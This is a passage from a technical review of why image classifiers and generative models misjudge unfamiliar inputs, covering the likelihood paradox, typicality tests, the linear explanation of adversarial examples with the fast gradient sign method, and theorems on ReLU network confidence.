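By 2018, generative models could handle small colour photographs, which allowed a more direct test of step 4. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of generative model on one collection of images and measured the likelihood they gave to another. Likelihood here means the model's density at an image. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it must be multiplied by the volume of a region to give a probability.

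Most of their analysis concerns Glow, a model that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers by a reversible function f. Training makes these numbers follow a bell curve as closely as possible. The log-likelihood of an image x is

ln p(x) = ln p_z(f(x)) + ln |det ∂f/∂x|,

where p_z is the density of the bell curve and the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

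| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | random pixels | 15.773 |
| CIFAR-10 | one flat grey image | 0.589 |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | FashionMNIST test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |
| FashionMNIST | random pixels | 8.686 |
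| FashionMNIST | one all-black image | 0.339 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles gave house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 pictures. The difference is 1.075 bits for each of the 3,072 values in an image, or about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so a few odd images don't explain the difference. Using this likelihood to pick out unfamiliar images would give an AUROC below 0.5. Two other designs, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, also gave house numbers a higher likelihood. Averaging five Glow models changed almost nothing, and stopping the training early would not have helped, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 pictures a lower likelihood than house numbers.

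House numbers are out of distribution for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but a person wouldn't call them rubbish. The random pixels and the flat grey image are rubbish. A minimum likelihood would have easily rejected the random pixels but accepted the grey image, which had a higher likelihood than every real photograph. Step 4 therefore holds for random pixels but not for rubbish in general. Nguyen and colleagues' evolved patterns, with their stripes and repeated shapes, are more regular than random pixels and less regular than flat grey, so these results don't show what likelihood Glow would assign them.

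Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term, which accounted for the house numbers' lead. But when they trained a version of Glow in which this term is the same for every image, the lead remained. For that version they could explain it by approximation. If two collections of images have the same mean, the gap between their expected log-likelihoods is roughly

½ Tr[H(Σ_new − Σ_train)],

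where H holds the second derivatives of the log-likelihood at the mean, the Σs are the covariances of the two collections, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the matrix. The log-likelihood curves downwards from the mean whatever weights the model has learned, so a collection with less variance scores higher. House numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 images in all three colour channels. Summed over the pixels, the variances are 49.6 against 61.9, 52.7 against 59.2, and 53.6 against 68.1. In Nalisnick and colleagues' phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

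They call the approximation crude, but it predicts that reducing an image's contrast, which moves every pixel towards mid-grey, will raise its likelihood. They tested this on both collections, and the likelihood rose in each.

### Why the likeliest image almost never occurs

A standard bell curve in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, shows how an input can have an enormous density and still be one that the model would never produce. A sample from it consists of 784 independent draws, so it is an image of static. The log-density at a point x is

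ln p(x) = −392 ln(2π) − ½‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, where every pixel has its average value and the image is flat grey. For a sample, ‖x‖² is the sum of 784 squared draws that average 1 each, so it is close to 784 and the distance is close to 28. The log-density at the origin is therefore about 392 nats (units of the natural logarithm) higher than at a typical sample, which makes the density itself about 10¹⁷⁰ times as high.

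Samples almost never fall near the origin because there is so little space there. Moving from a distance of 28 to a distance of 14 raises the density by a factor of e²⁹⁴. But a ball of radius 14 has only 1/2⁷⁸⁴, or about 1/e⁵⁴³, of the volume of a ball of radius 28, which far outweighs the gain in density. The chance that a sample falls within 14 of the origin is less than one in 10¹⁰⁸.

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its own training data, but its samples never look like house numbers.

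### Testing for typicality

If samples almost never come from the region of highest density, a detector should reject inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose a test of this kind. For a batch of M inputs it computes

| −(1/M) Σ ln p(x_m) − H |,

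where H is the model's entropy, the average of −ln p over its own samples. In practice they estimate H from the training images. They then draw many batches from held-out images of the same kind and set the threshold so that about 1% of those batches would exceed it.

In the 784-dimensional example with a single input, the statistic reduces to ½|784 − ‖x‖²|. The flat grey image is at the origin, where the statistic is 392. The log-density of a sample has a standard deviation of about 20, so the image fails the test by a wide margin.

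On real images, the test worked best when applied to batches. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of the batches of two house-number images and all of the batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. Testing batches would help detect that a camera now faces a different scene, but a classifier needs a test that can pick out a single strange image among ordinary ones.

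Some datasets passed the test even in large batches. A PixelCNN trained on images of clothing gave letters of the alphabet almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of the batches of 25 letters. A Glow model trained on celebrities' faces gave CIFAR-10 images likelihoods closer to the expected value than those it gave new faces. Setting an upper or lower limit on likelihood, or both, cannot separate datasets whose likelihoods coincide.

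The bell curve shows why this can happen. An image in which every pixel equals 1 is a flat, slightly lighter grey. Its ‖x‖² is 784, so its typicality statistic is zero, the best possible value, although no sample would look like it. A variant of the test described in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) uses the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the input. Here the gradient is −x, so its length is 0 at the origin and about 28 at a typical sample, but it is also 28 at the lighter grey image.

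A detector could still catch that image because its pixels don't vary as independent draws would. But the pixels of real photographs aren't independent either, so the detector would first have to transform them into values that are. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) warns that this may be too difficult with finite samples and imperfect models.

### Bad estimates or the wrong question

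The paradox may arise simply because the models estimate p(x) poorly. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which a bell curve, fitted to data of a different shape, peaks at zero, a value highly atypical of the data. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) questions trusting one network's p(x) on unfamiliar inputs while distrusting another's p(y|x), since training fits both to the same kind of data in much the same way.

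Step 2 also applies to density models, except that a density must integrate to one, so it can't be high everywhere, as a classifier's confidence can. But this limits the total and barely restricts the density at any particular image. A model can assign a huge density to a tiny region while barely lowering the likelihood of its training data.

The choice of model seems to matter. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection* notes that certain energy-based models, which learn a score for each input and derive the density from it, give these outliers a lower likelihood. Its experiments also suggest that the densities from these models can be inaccurate far from the data, so the models may produce the desired result for the wrong reasons.

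A better density estimate might not be enough, however. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that even the true density depends on how the data are represented. Suppose a sensor records brightness x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that every value has a density of 1. Storing x² instead loses no information, but the density becomes 1/(2x), which is 5 for a brightness of 0.1 and 0.56 for a brightness of 0.9. The darker reading now has nine times the density of the brighter one, so a detector that relied on density could treat them differently, even though only the storage format changed.

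Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of representation can give the points any positive densities. In particular, it can make the density the same everywhere, so neither a density threshold nor the typicality test can reject anything. Even if the data must follow a fixed distribution such as a bell curve, a suitable change can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one.

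Another example uses pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels in a picture are shades of black spread over a wide range, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels fall within a small range of colours, so their density is about 10⁻³, the same as that of the black ones. Only the dark grey, at 10⁻⁴, counts as an outlier by density, although a person looking at the picture would pick out the white pixels.

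These proofs rule out a guarantee that densities will detect anomalies, but densities may still work in some cases. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose a representation to defeat a detector, though cameras and image processing also shape the data for reasons unrelated to anomalies. They mention a rival analysis based on the assumption that normal and anomalous inputs never overlap, which would mean that failures come from bad density estimates. If no digit could look like static, static would have zero density under the true distribution of digits, and no reversible change of representation could make that density positive. They reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data makes the density positive everywhere.

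Their preferred alternative is to compare two densities, p(x) for the familiar inputs and p_bg(x) for a background of anomalies. A change of representation multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. This requires specifying in advance how anomalies are distributed. With equal numbers of digits and background images, the probability that an image is a digit is p(x)/(p(x) + p_bg(x)), which is what an ordinary two-class classifier learns if it trains on both. The ratio therefore leads back to Bromley and Denker's remedy of training on rubbish, and someone still has to choose which rubbish to use.

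### Later proposals

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several attempts to correct the likelihood, including ratios, typicality and adjustments for image complexity. It criticizes them all for reducing the model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method uses a probabilistic circuit, a network whose nodes each compute a likelihood, and keeps the responses of all the nodes. Like the typicality test, it judges inputs in batches.

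One can also model the features that a classifier computes instead of the pixels. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (2020) fits a mixture of bell curves to these features and reports low likelihoods for out-of-distribution inputs, adversarial examples and ordinary test images that the classifier gets wrong. This result makes sense if, as Nalisnick and colleagues suspect, pixel models mostly capture low-level statistics such as contrast. But features are also a representation of the input, so Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies to them too, and a fooling image that reproduces the features of a real starfish would still receive a high likelihood.

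*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) continues work on the paradox in models like Glow. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *DUO* (2026) instead use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

A diffusion model can also act as a generative classifier. It adds noise to an image, tries to remove the noise once for each class label, and picks the label that gives the smallest error. If a softmax turns these errors into probabilities, the confidence again depends only on the differences between the errors. Static could produce a large error under every label and still get high confidence for the label whose error is slightly smaller. To reject static, the system would also need a way to decide when the errors themselves are too large.

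## The linear explanation of adversarial examples

Modelling the inputs doesn't explain why a classifier is so confident about strange ones. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to explain this confidence by the shape of the function that the network computes. They developed their explanation for adversarial examples, then applied it to rubbish inputs, which belong to no class.

Earlier explanations attributed adversarial examples to extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting. If a network's output can jump sharply between neighbouring inputs, there may be small pockets of wrong answers close to every correct one. Szegedy and colleagues, who reported adversarial examples in 2013, compared them to the rational numbers. A number drawn at random is almost never rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial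 Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) extend the comparison to a classifier that separates positive numbers from negative ones but gets every rational number wrong. It would pass any test on randomly drawn numbers, even though it misclassifies numbers arbitrarily close to each of them. Tanay and Griffin object that nobody had explained why a network would learn such a strange rule.

Two findings were also hard to explain by extreme nonlinearity. Softmax regression has adversarial examples even though it has no hidden layers, and an image altered to fool one network often fools others, including networks with a different design or different training data.

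### The dot-product argument

Take a classifier with two classes whose score is a weighted sum of n inputs plus a constant, and whose probability for the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−score)). Suppose that someone may change each input by at most ε. A change η moves the score by the dot product

w·η = w₁η₁ + … + w_nη_n.

To raise the score as much as possible, each input should change by the full ε, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative. Every term is then positive, and the score rises by

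ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each input is the same however many inputs there are, but the total effect grows with n.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If the average weight is 0.05 and each pixel changes by 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white, the score moves by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. This would raise a score of −2 to 1.92, and the probability of the first class from 0.12 to 0.87.

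Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.05, the typical movement is εm√n, which is 0.14, and the probability stays between about 0.11 and 0.13. A change whose signs match the weights has √n, or 28, times the effect. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers, the factor is 388. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still fail on a much fainter pattern that lines up with its weights.

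A linear classifier responds to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the image are far stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside another. They add that many digital images store only 256 levels per pixel and discard anything finer, so a classifier should ignore changes smaller than one level.

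### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single set of weights linking pixels to the output, but if it is nearly linear around an image, its gradient there can stand in for those weights. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that most networks are close to linear because their designers wanted them to be easy to train. A maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums, is piecewise linear, like a ReLU. Sigmoid units flatten out at both ends, but people tune sigmoid networks so that the units stay mostly in the steep, nearly straight middle.

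The fast gradient sign method follows directly from this. It changes the image by

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, θ the network's weights, x the image and y its correct label. One pass through the network gives the loss, and a pass backwards gives its gradient with respect to every pixel. The method then adds ε to each pixel where the gradient is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. It involves no search. For a two-class linear classifier it finds the worst change that the limit allows, and for a deep network it finds an approximation whose quality depends on how linear the network is.

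In the best-known example, which Buckner reproduces, GoogLeNet labelled an altered photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Each pixel changed by 0.007, about one step of an 8-bit image, which is too little for people to see.

On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white.

| Classifier | Error on altered digits | Average confidence when wrong |
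|---|---|---|
| softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10 did no better, with 87.15% errors at an ε of 0.1 and an average probability of 96.6% for the wrong labels. The RBF network also made many mistakes, but its confidence fell from 60.6% on ordinary digits to almost nothing on the altered digits that it got wrong. (This is possible because the network scores each class separately instead of using a softmax.)

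Changing a pixel by a quarter of its range is a large change. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people can easily read the altered digits. But changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 7, and a typical digit is only about 9 from a blank image. The panda example is a better test of whether tiny changes are enough to fool a classifier.

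Goodfellow and colleagues regard the success of such a crude method as evidence of linearity. If a network's output varied erratically, its gradient at the original image would be a poor guide to its output some distance away. They also took one image of a 4 and plotted the ten logits as ε varied. The curves were visibly made of straight pieces, and the wrong labels held over long stretches of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, scattered pockets.

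"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested model averaging. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of digits altered to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when the alteration targeted only one member. Training a network on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. This follows from the dot-product argument, since random noise has almost no effect on the score and so rarely gives the network a hard example to learn from.

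### Agreement between models

Under the linear explanation, any large enough change to an image will fool a network if it has a positive dot product with the loss gradient, so the changes that work cover a broad range of directions. Many of them will also fool another network with a roughly similar gradient. If every network had its own pockets of errors, there would be no particular reason to expect an image that fooled one to fool another, let alone to get the same wrong label.

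Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the gradients are similar because all these networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Different samples of handwritten digits should produce nearly the same linear weights, for the same reason that a classifier trained on one sample works on another. To test this, they altered digits to fool a deep maxout network, then classified them with softmax regression and a shallow RBF network.

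| Models compared | Same label, all digits that maxout got wrong | Same label, only digits that both got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| softmax regression and maxout | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF and maxout | 16.0% | 54.3% |
| RBF and softmax regression | not reported | 53.6% |

The middle column depends heavily on how often each model makes mistakes, so the right-hand column is the fairer comparison. Two models choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time. Softmax regression, which is linear, agreed with the maxout network far more often than that.

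The RBF network's 54.3% is harder to interpret. Its units aren't linear, yet it agreed with maxout about five times as often as chance would predict, and Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that its behaviour has a strong linear component. But some agreement would occur without any linearity, because some digits look alike. A distorted 4 that no longer passes for a 4 is more likely to pass for a 9 than for a 0, whatever the classifier. The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% is therefore better evidence for the linear explanation than the 84.6% alone. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour is a major cause of the shared mistakes.

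### Linear classifiers that resist

Tanay and Griffin dispute the role of dimension in the derivation. A matched change moves the score by εmn, but the ordinary score w·x also grows with n if the added pixels and weights are like the existing ones. The effect of the change depends on the ratio of the two, which stays the same as n grows.

Tanay and Griffin checked this with a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They trained one SVM to tell 3s from 7s in the usual 28 by 28 images and another to do so in versions enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To make the SVMs misclassify 99% of the test digits, they had to move the small images a distance of 4.6 and the large ones a distance of 31. Spread over the pixels, both are changes of about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was no easier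 to fool when the images had more than 50 times as many pixels.

The result depends on how the extra pixels are produced. Enlarging a digit adds pixels that repeat their neighbours, so their contributions to the ordinary score, w·x, add up. When the weights are unrelated to the input, the contributions partly cancel, as random changes do, and the ordinary score grows only with √n. The matched change still grows with n, so it increases relative to the ordinary score as the input gets larger. Tanay and Griffin are right that a large n is not enough, but it can matter a great deal when the weights are only loosely related to the input.

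They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated new images perfectly. It gave the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. Small changes to 5,000 equally weighted pixels do add up to a large change in score, as the dot-product argument predicts, but the difference in score between black and white is correspondingly large. To reach the boundary, each pixel on the right must change by 0.5, which turns that half mid-grey. A person would also place that image halfway between the classes.

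Even when linear classifiers fail, they may fail in a different way from deep networks. The change that fools a linear classifier on 3s and 7s is plainly visible, and Tanay and Griffin point out that it looks roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, so it is not very puzzling that it works. The change that fools GoogLeNet is more puzzling because it is invisible and looks like noise.

### Boundary tilting

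Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between the classes lies close to the data. Suppose every input in the data has two coordinates. The first is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and the second is always zero. A classifier whose score is the first coordinate classifies all the data correctly, and an input has to move a distance of 1 to reach the boundary. Now add ten times the second coordinate to the score. This doesn't change the classifier's answers on the data, because the second coordinate is zero there. But it tilts the boundary, so a change of just over 0.1 in the second coordinate can flip the label.

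Real images vary at least a little in most directions, so tilting the boundary usually affects accuracy, but the effect can be tiny. Tanay and Griffin calculate it for data that follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle towards the second direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data.

Overfitting can cause the tilt. In the problem with black and white halves, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label correctly more than half the time. An SVM that was allowed to make some training errors stayed within 3 degrees of the ideal direction. Another SVM, which had to fit every training image, separated even the noise images, and its direction was about 87 degrees from the ideal one. Barely visible changes to an image could fool it. These changes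 had the same noisy look as the one that fools GoogLeNet, even though this classifier was linear.

On the 3s and 7s, weakening the SVM's regularization also tilted its boundary. The tilt, measured from a boundary perpendicular to the line between the class averages, rose from 5% to 92% of a right angle. Test error was lowest at an intermediate tilt. But overfitting can't fully explain adversarial examples, even for linear classifiers. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to have the same variance before training, the SVM's test error improved slightly, to 1.2%, while its tilt reached 95%. An attacker could then change the label by altering pixels near the edge of the image, without changing the digit.

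They could not test their hypothesis that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of the same problem because, they say, nobody yet knew how to restrain deep networks effectively. Their experiments do establish that linearity alone does not determine how vulnerable a classifier is, since two linear classifiers trained on the same images can differ enormously in vulnerability, depending on which directions they use.

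### Faint features that predict the label

Overfitting has trouble explaining why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks that fitted the accidents of different training samples should make different mistakes. Buckner describes experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that suggest another source for the shared mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on adversarial images, labeled with the wrong classes that the alterations aimed for, and these networks classified new natural images well. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the networks could not have learned features from them that applied to ordinary photographs. When the researchers removed such features from the training images, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate.

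They concluded that networks rely on "non-robust" features, patterns that help predict the label but that people don't perceive. Different networks learn the same patterns because they are in the data. According to Buckner, several groups published commentaries on these experiments, and even the initial sceptics replicated and extended the results.

These findings are compatible with the dot-product argument, as a simple case shows. Suppose that each of 784 pixels is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus a shift of 0.1 up or down, depending on the class. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But a linear classifier that adds up all the pixels, with the right signs, gives an average score of 78.4 for one class and −78.4 for the other, with a standard deviation of 28, so it is right 99.7% of the time. Moving each pixel by 0.2 against the true class, which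 is only a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, swaps the two average scores and makes the classifier wrong 99.7% of the time.

This classifier has not overfitted. No other classifier could do better on such data, and one trained on a different sample would have nearly the same weights, so the same altered images would fool both. With 150,528 inputs, a shift of 0.007 in each would be enough for the same accuracy, and a change of 0.014 in each would reverse the labels. A large image can hold signals that are each far too faint to see but reliable together. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits were no easier to attack than the originals, because enlarging them added no such signals.

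Linearity explains how a small change can reverse the score in this example, but the score changes steeply in those directions because of the data. A nonlinear classifier equally accurate on the same data would have to use the same faint shifts and would be just as vulnerable to them.

### Counting the bends

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the premise that networks are linear around an image. Its method finds every point at which a straight line between two inputs crosses from one of a ReLU network's linear regions to the next. The method works through the network layer by layer, splitting the line wherever a unit switches on or off.

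They applied it to the line from a test image to its version altered by the gradient sign method. The line crossed many regions, whereas it would have stayed in one if the network were linear between the two images. It also tended to cross more regions than a line in a random direction. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, the median line in the gradient sign direction crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as the random lines, though about a quarter of the gradient sign lines crossed no more than the random ones.

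Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the linear explanation doesn't need exact linearity, as long as the gradient stays roughly the same from one region to the next. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the rest of the line, and found an average error of more than 250%. They conclude that this falsifies the explanation's fundamental assumption.

The gradient comparison is much stronger evidence than the number of regions, because a function can have hundreds of slight bends and still be almost straight. The comparison shows that the original gradient doesn't accurately describe the network along the line, but the attack can succeed anyway. The change in the output depends only on the part of the gradient that points along the line, so large differences in other directions don't affect it. A steeper slope along the line also produces a large error,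 but it makes the attack work better than the linear estimate predicts. An average error for the whole gradient doesn't distinguish these cases from one in which the slope reverses.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary networks for the same change in input. The resistant networks were therefore closer to linear, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. The result makes sense if vulnerability depends on how steep the function is, since a small change in input has little effect on a linear function with a gentle slope.

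### Proofs for random networks

Mathematicians have proved more about networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, consider random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Each network outputs a single score, and the sign of the score determines the class. The paper proves that for most such networks and most inputs x, some change to x of length at most about ‖x‖/√d flips the sign, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is its number of dimensions. Following the gradient in small steps finds such a change.

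Their proof shows that the gradient stays above a fixed size everywhere in a ball around the input, and that the score at the centre is small enough for descent along the gradient to take it past zero within the ball. The path may bend, so the network doesn't have to be nearly linear. In a small experiment on networks trained to tell odd digits from even ones, with every image scaled to a length of 28, most images had an adversarial example only a few units away.

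Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove near-linearity itself, for networks with one hidden layer. The score is

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ·x),

where k is the number of hidden units, each a_ℓ is +1 or −1 at random, each w_ℓ is a random vector of length about 1, and ψ is the ReLU or a smoother function. The input has length √d. With ReLUs, both the score and the length of the gradient are typically around 0.7. If the gradient stayed constant, a step of length 1 or so along it would usually be enough to change the sign. For an input with 784 numbers, whose length is 28, that is a change of about 4%.

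The gradient stays nearly constant over such a step, despite the network's many bends. Suppose the network has 50,000 hidden units. A step of length 1 in a typical direction switches about 1.1% of them on or off, so the step crosses about 570 bends. Each switch adds or removes only a tiny part of the gradient, and these parts have random signs, so together they change the gradient by only about 15%. This network would be highly nonlinear by a count like Sotoudeh and Thakur's, but a single gradient step would still fool it.

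Bubeck and colleagues therefore distinguish three scales. At distances much smaller than 1, the individual bends matter. At distances comparable to the length of the input, the function may be very complicated. In between, where the adversarial examples lie, it is almost linear. They present the theorem as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. In their experiments, one step fooled every network with one hidden layer once the input size and the width were larger than 50. Deeper networks behaved the same way when they were wide enough.

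*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is too narrow compared with the widest. The required change, as a fraction of the input's length, again shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. But if the number of layers grows fast enough with the input size, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, so small changes cannot flip the output's sign. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a wider range of unit types in networks with one hidden layer, where the relative size of the required change again goes to zero as the network grows.

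The weights in these proofs are unrelated to the input. A change matched to the weights outgrows the ordinary score under that condition, but training removes it. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's gradient measurements suggest that at least some do not. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) studies the robustness of trained ReLU networks. Implicit bias is the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

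Adversarial examples can also arise without near-linearity. Daniely and Schacham describe earlier results by Fawzi and colleagues for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere or cube. However such a space is divided into a few large classes, most points lie close to a point in another class, so every classifier that makes this division is vulnerable, linear or not. Daniely's 2025 proof for random convolutional networks also relies on isoperimetric inequalities, which concern the size of a region's boundary. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continues the theory of convolutional networks.

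### The version that survives

Linear behaviour in high dimensions is not sufficient for adversarial examples, so Goodfellow and colleagues' strongest claim is false as stated. The SVM on black and white halves is linear and has 10,000 inputs, but it has no adversarial examples. An ordinary trained network is also not exactly linear between an image and its altered version.

If the slope of the score in some direction persists over a short distance, and is steep enough compared with the score itself, many small changes in that direction will add up and flip the label. Random changes of the same size will mostly cancel. This weaker form of the linear explanation requires neither exact linearity nor pockets of errors, and it explains why one gradient calculation is so often enough to flip the label. It has been proved for random networks of moderate depth. The success of the gradient sign method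 is substantial but indirect evidence that it also holds for trained networks.

The weaker claim doesn't explain why a trained network's output changes sharply in response to input changes that people can't see. Tilted decision boundaries and faint predictive features could each cause this, but they have different implications for whether adversarial examples transfer between networks. Features present in the data should fool independently trained networks in the same way, whereas a tilt that fits the accidents of one training sample should not. The agreement between models therefore favours faint features as the explanation for mistakes that networks share, but it is little evidence about mistakes peculiar to one network.

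Adversarial examples test the slope of a class score only over a short distance. Rubbish inputs such as static can be much further from the training data, so the linear explanation applies to them only if the score keeps rising over that whole distance.

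## Why confidence grows far from the training data

In a linear classifier, the score keeps rising with distance. Suppose a two-class classifier has no constant term and 784 weights with a typical size of 0.05, and the input is static. Most of the pixels' contributions cancel, as the dot-product argument predicts, but the remainder is proportional to the strength of the static. If the pixels have a standard deviation of 0.1, the score has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the median confidence is 52%. The median confidence rises to 72% when the pixels' standard deviation is 1 and to 99% when it is 5, even though the stronger static is no more like either class than the weaker static.

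Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that finding a confident rubbish example for a linear model only requires a point far enough from the data. They expected RBF networks to be immune, because the output of an RBF unit decreases with distance.

### The Gaussian static test

The test used 10,000 images of static with 784 pixels each, and every pixel was drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier's answer counted as an error if it gave any class a probability above 50%. The CIFAR-10 network was tested on 1,000 images with 3,072 values each.

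| Classifier | Training data | Errors on static | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| maxout network with a separate output per class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | no errors |
| convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Softmax regression also failed on most images, so the problem isn't limited to deep networks, although the deep network with a softmax failed far more often. Giving the deep network a separate output for each class reduced its error rate by about 30 percentage points, but it still failed on most of the static.

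The errors were concentrated in a few classes. The CIFAR-10 network classified 49.7% of its errors as frogs and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. Similarly, the MNIST network predicted 5 most often and never predicted 8. Even a linear classifier should show some skew. On static, the spread of a class's logit is proportional to the length of its weight vector, so classes with long weight vectors have the highest logit more often.

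The static does not consist of valid images that a camera or scanner could produce, so these results are less alarming than they look. If black is 0 and white is 1, half of the pixel values are below 0 and about a sixth are above 1. Each image's distance from an all-black image is about 28, compared with about 9 for a typical digit. After preprocessing, the CIFAR-10 static had roughly twice the standard deviation of the photographs. The test still confirms that these networks are confident far from their training data.

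### The theorem for ReLU networks

Hein and colleagues proved that distance alone is enough to make a ReLU network confident. For almost every input, the network's confidence approaches 100% as all the input's values are multiplied by a growing factor. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative sums instead of setting them to zero.

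Within each linear region, the logit of class k is v_k·x + c_k, where v_k is a list of slopes and c_k is a constant. The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have exactly the same slopes in the same region. If they did, the gap between their logits would stay constant there instead of growing. This would happen, for example, if every unit in some layer output zero throughout a region. Hein and colleagues consider identical slopes hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless the network's output is constant anyway. Even if two classes did have the same slopes in a region, the theorem would fail only for inputs whose scaled versions end up in that region.

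The proof has four steps:

1. There are finitely many linear regions, and each is convex. With N units that are each on or off, there are at most 2^N combinations. Each combination holds on a set of inputs defined by linear inequalities, and such a set contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points.
2. The points ax form a ray from the origin. If the ray left a region and later returned, the segment between the two visits would lie outside the region, which contradicts step 1. The ray therefore visits each region at most once, and beyond some value of a it stays in a single region for ever.
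3. In this last region, the gap between classes k and j is a(v_k − v_j)·x + c_k − c_j. Let k be the class with the largest v_k·x. Because no two classes have the same slopes, ties for the largest value occur only on a set of inputs with zero volume, which is why the theorem says "almost every". For all other inputs, the gap between k and each other class grows without limit.
4. Every exp(−gap) in the formula for the confidence therefore goes to zero, and the confidence goes to 100%.

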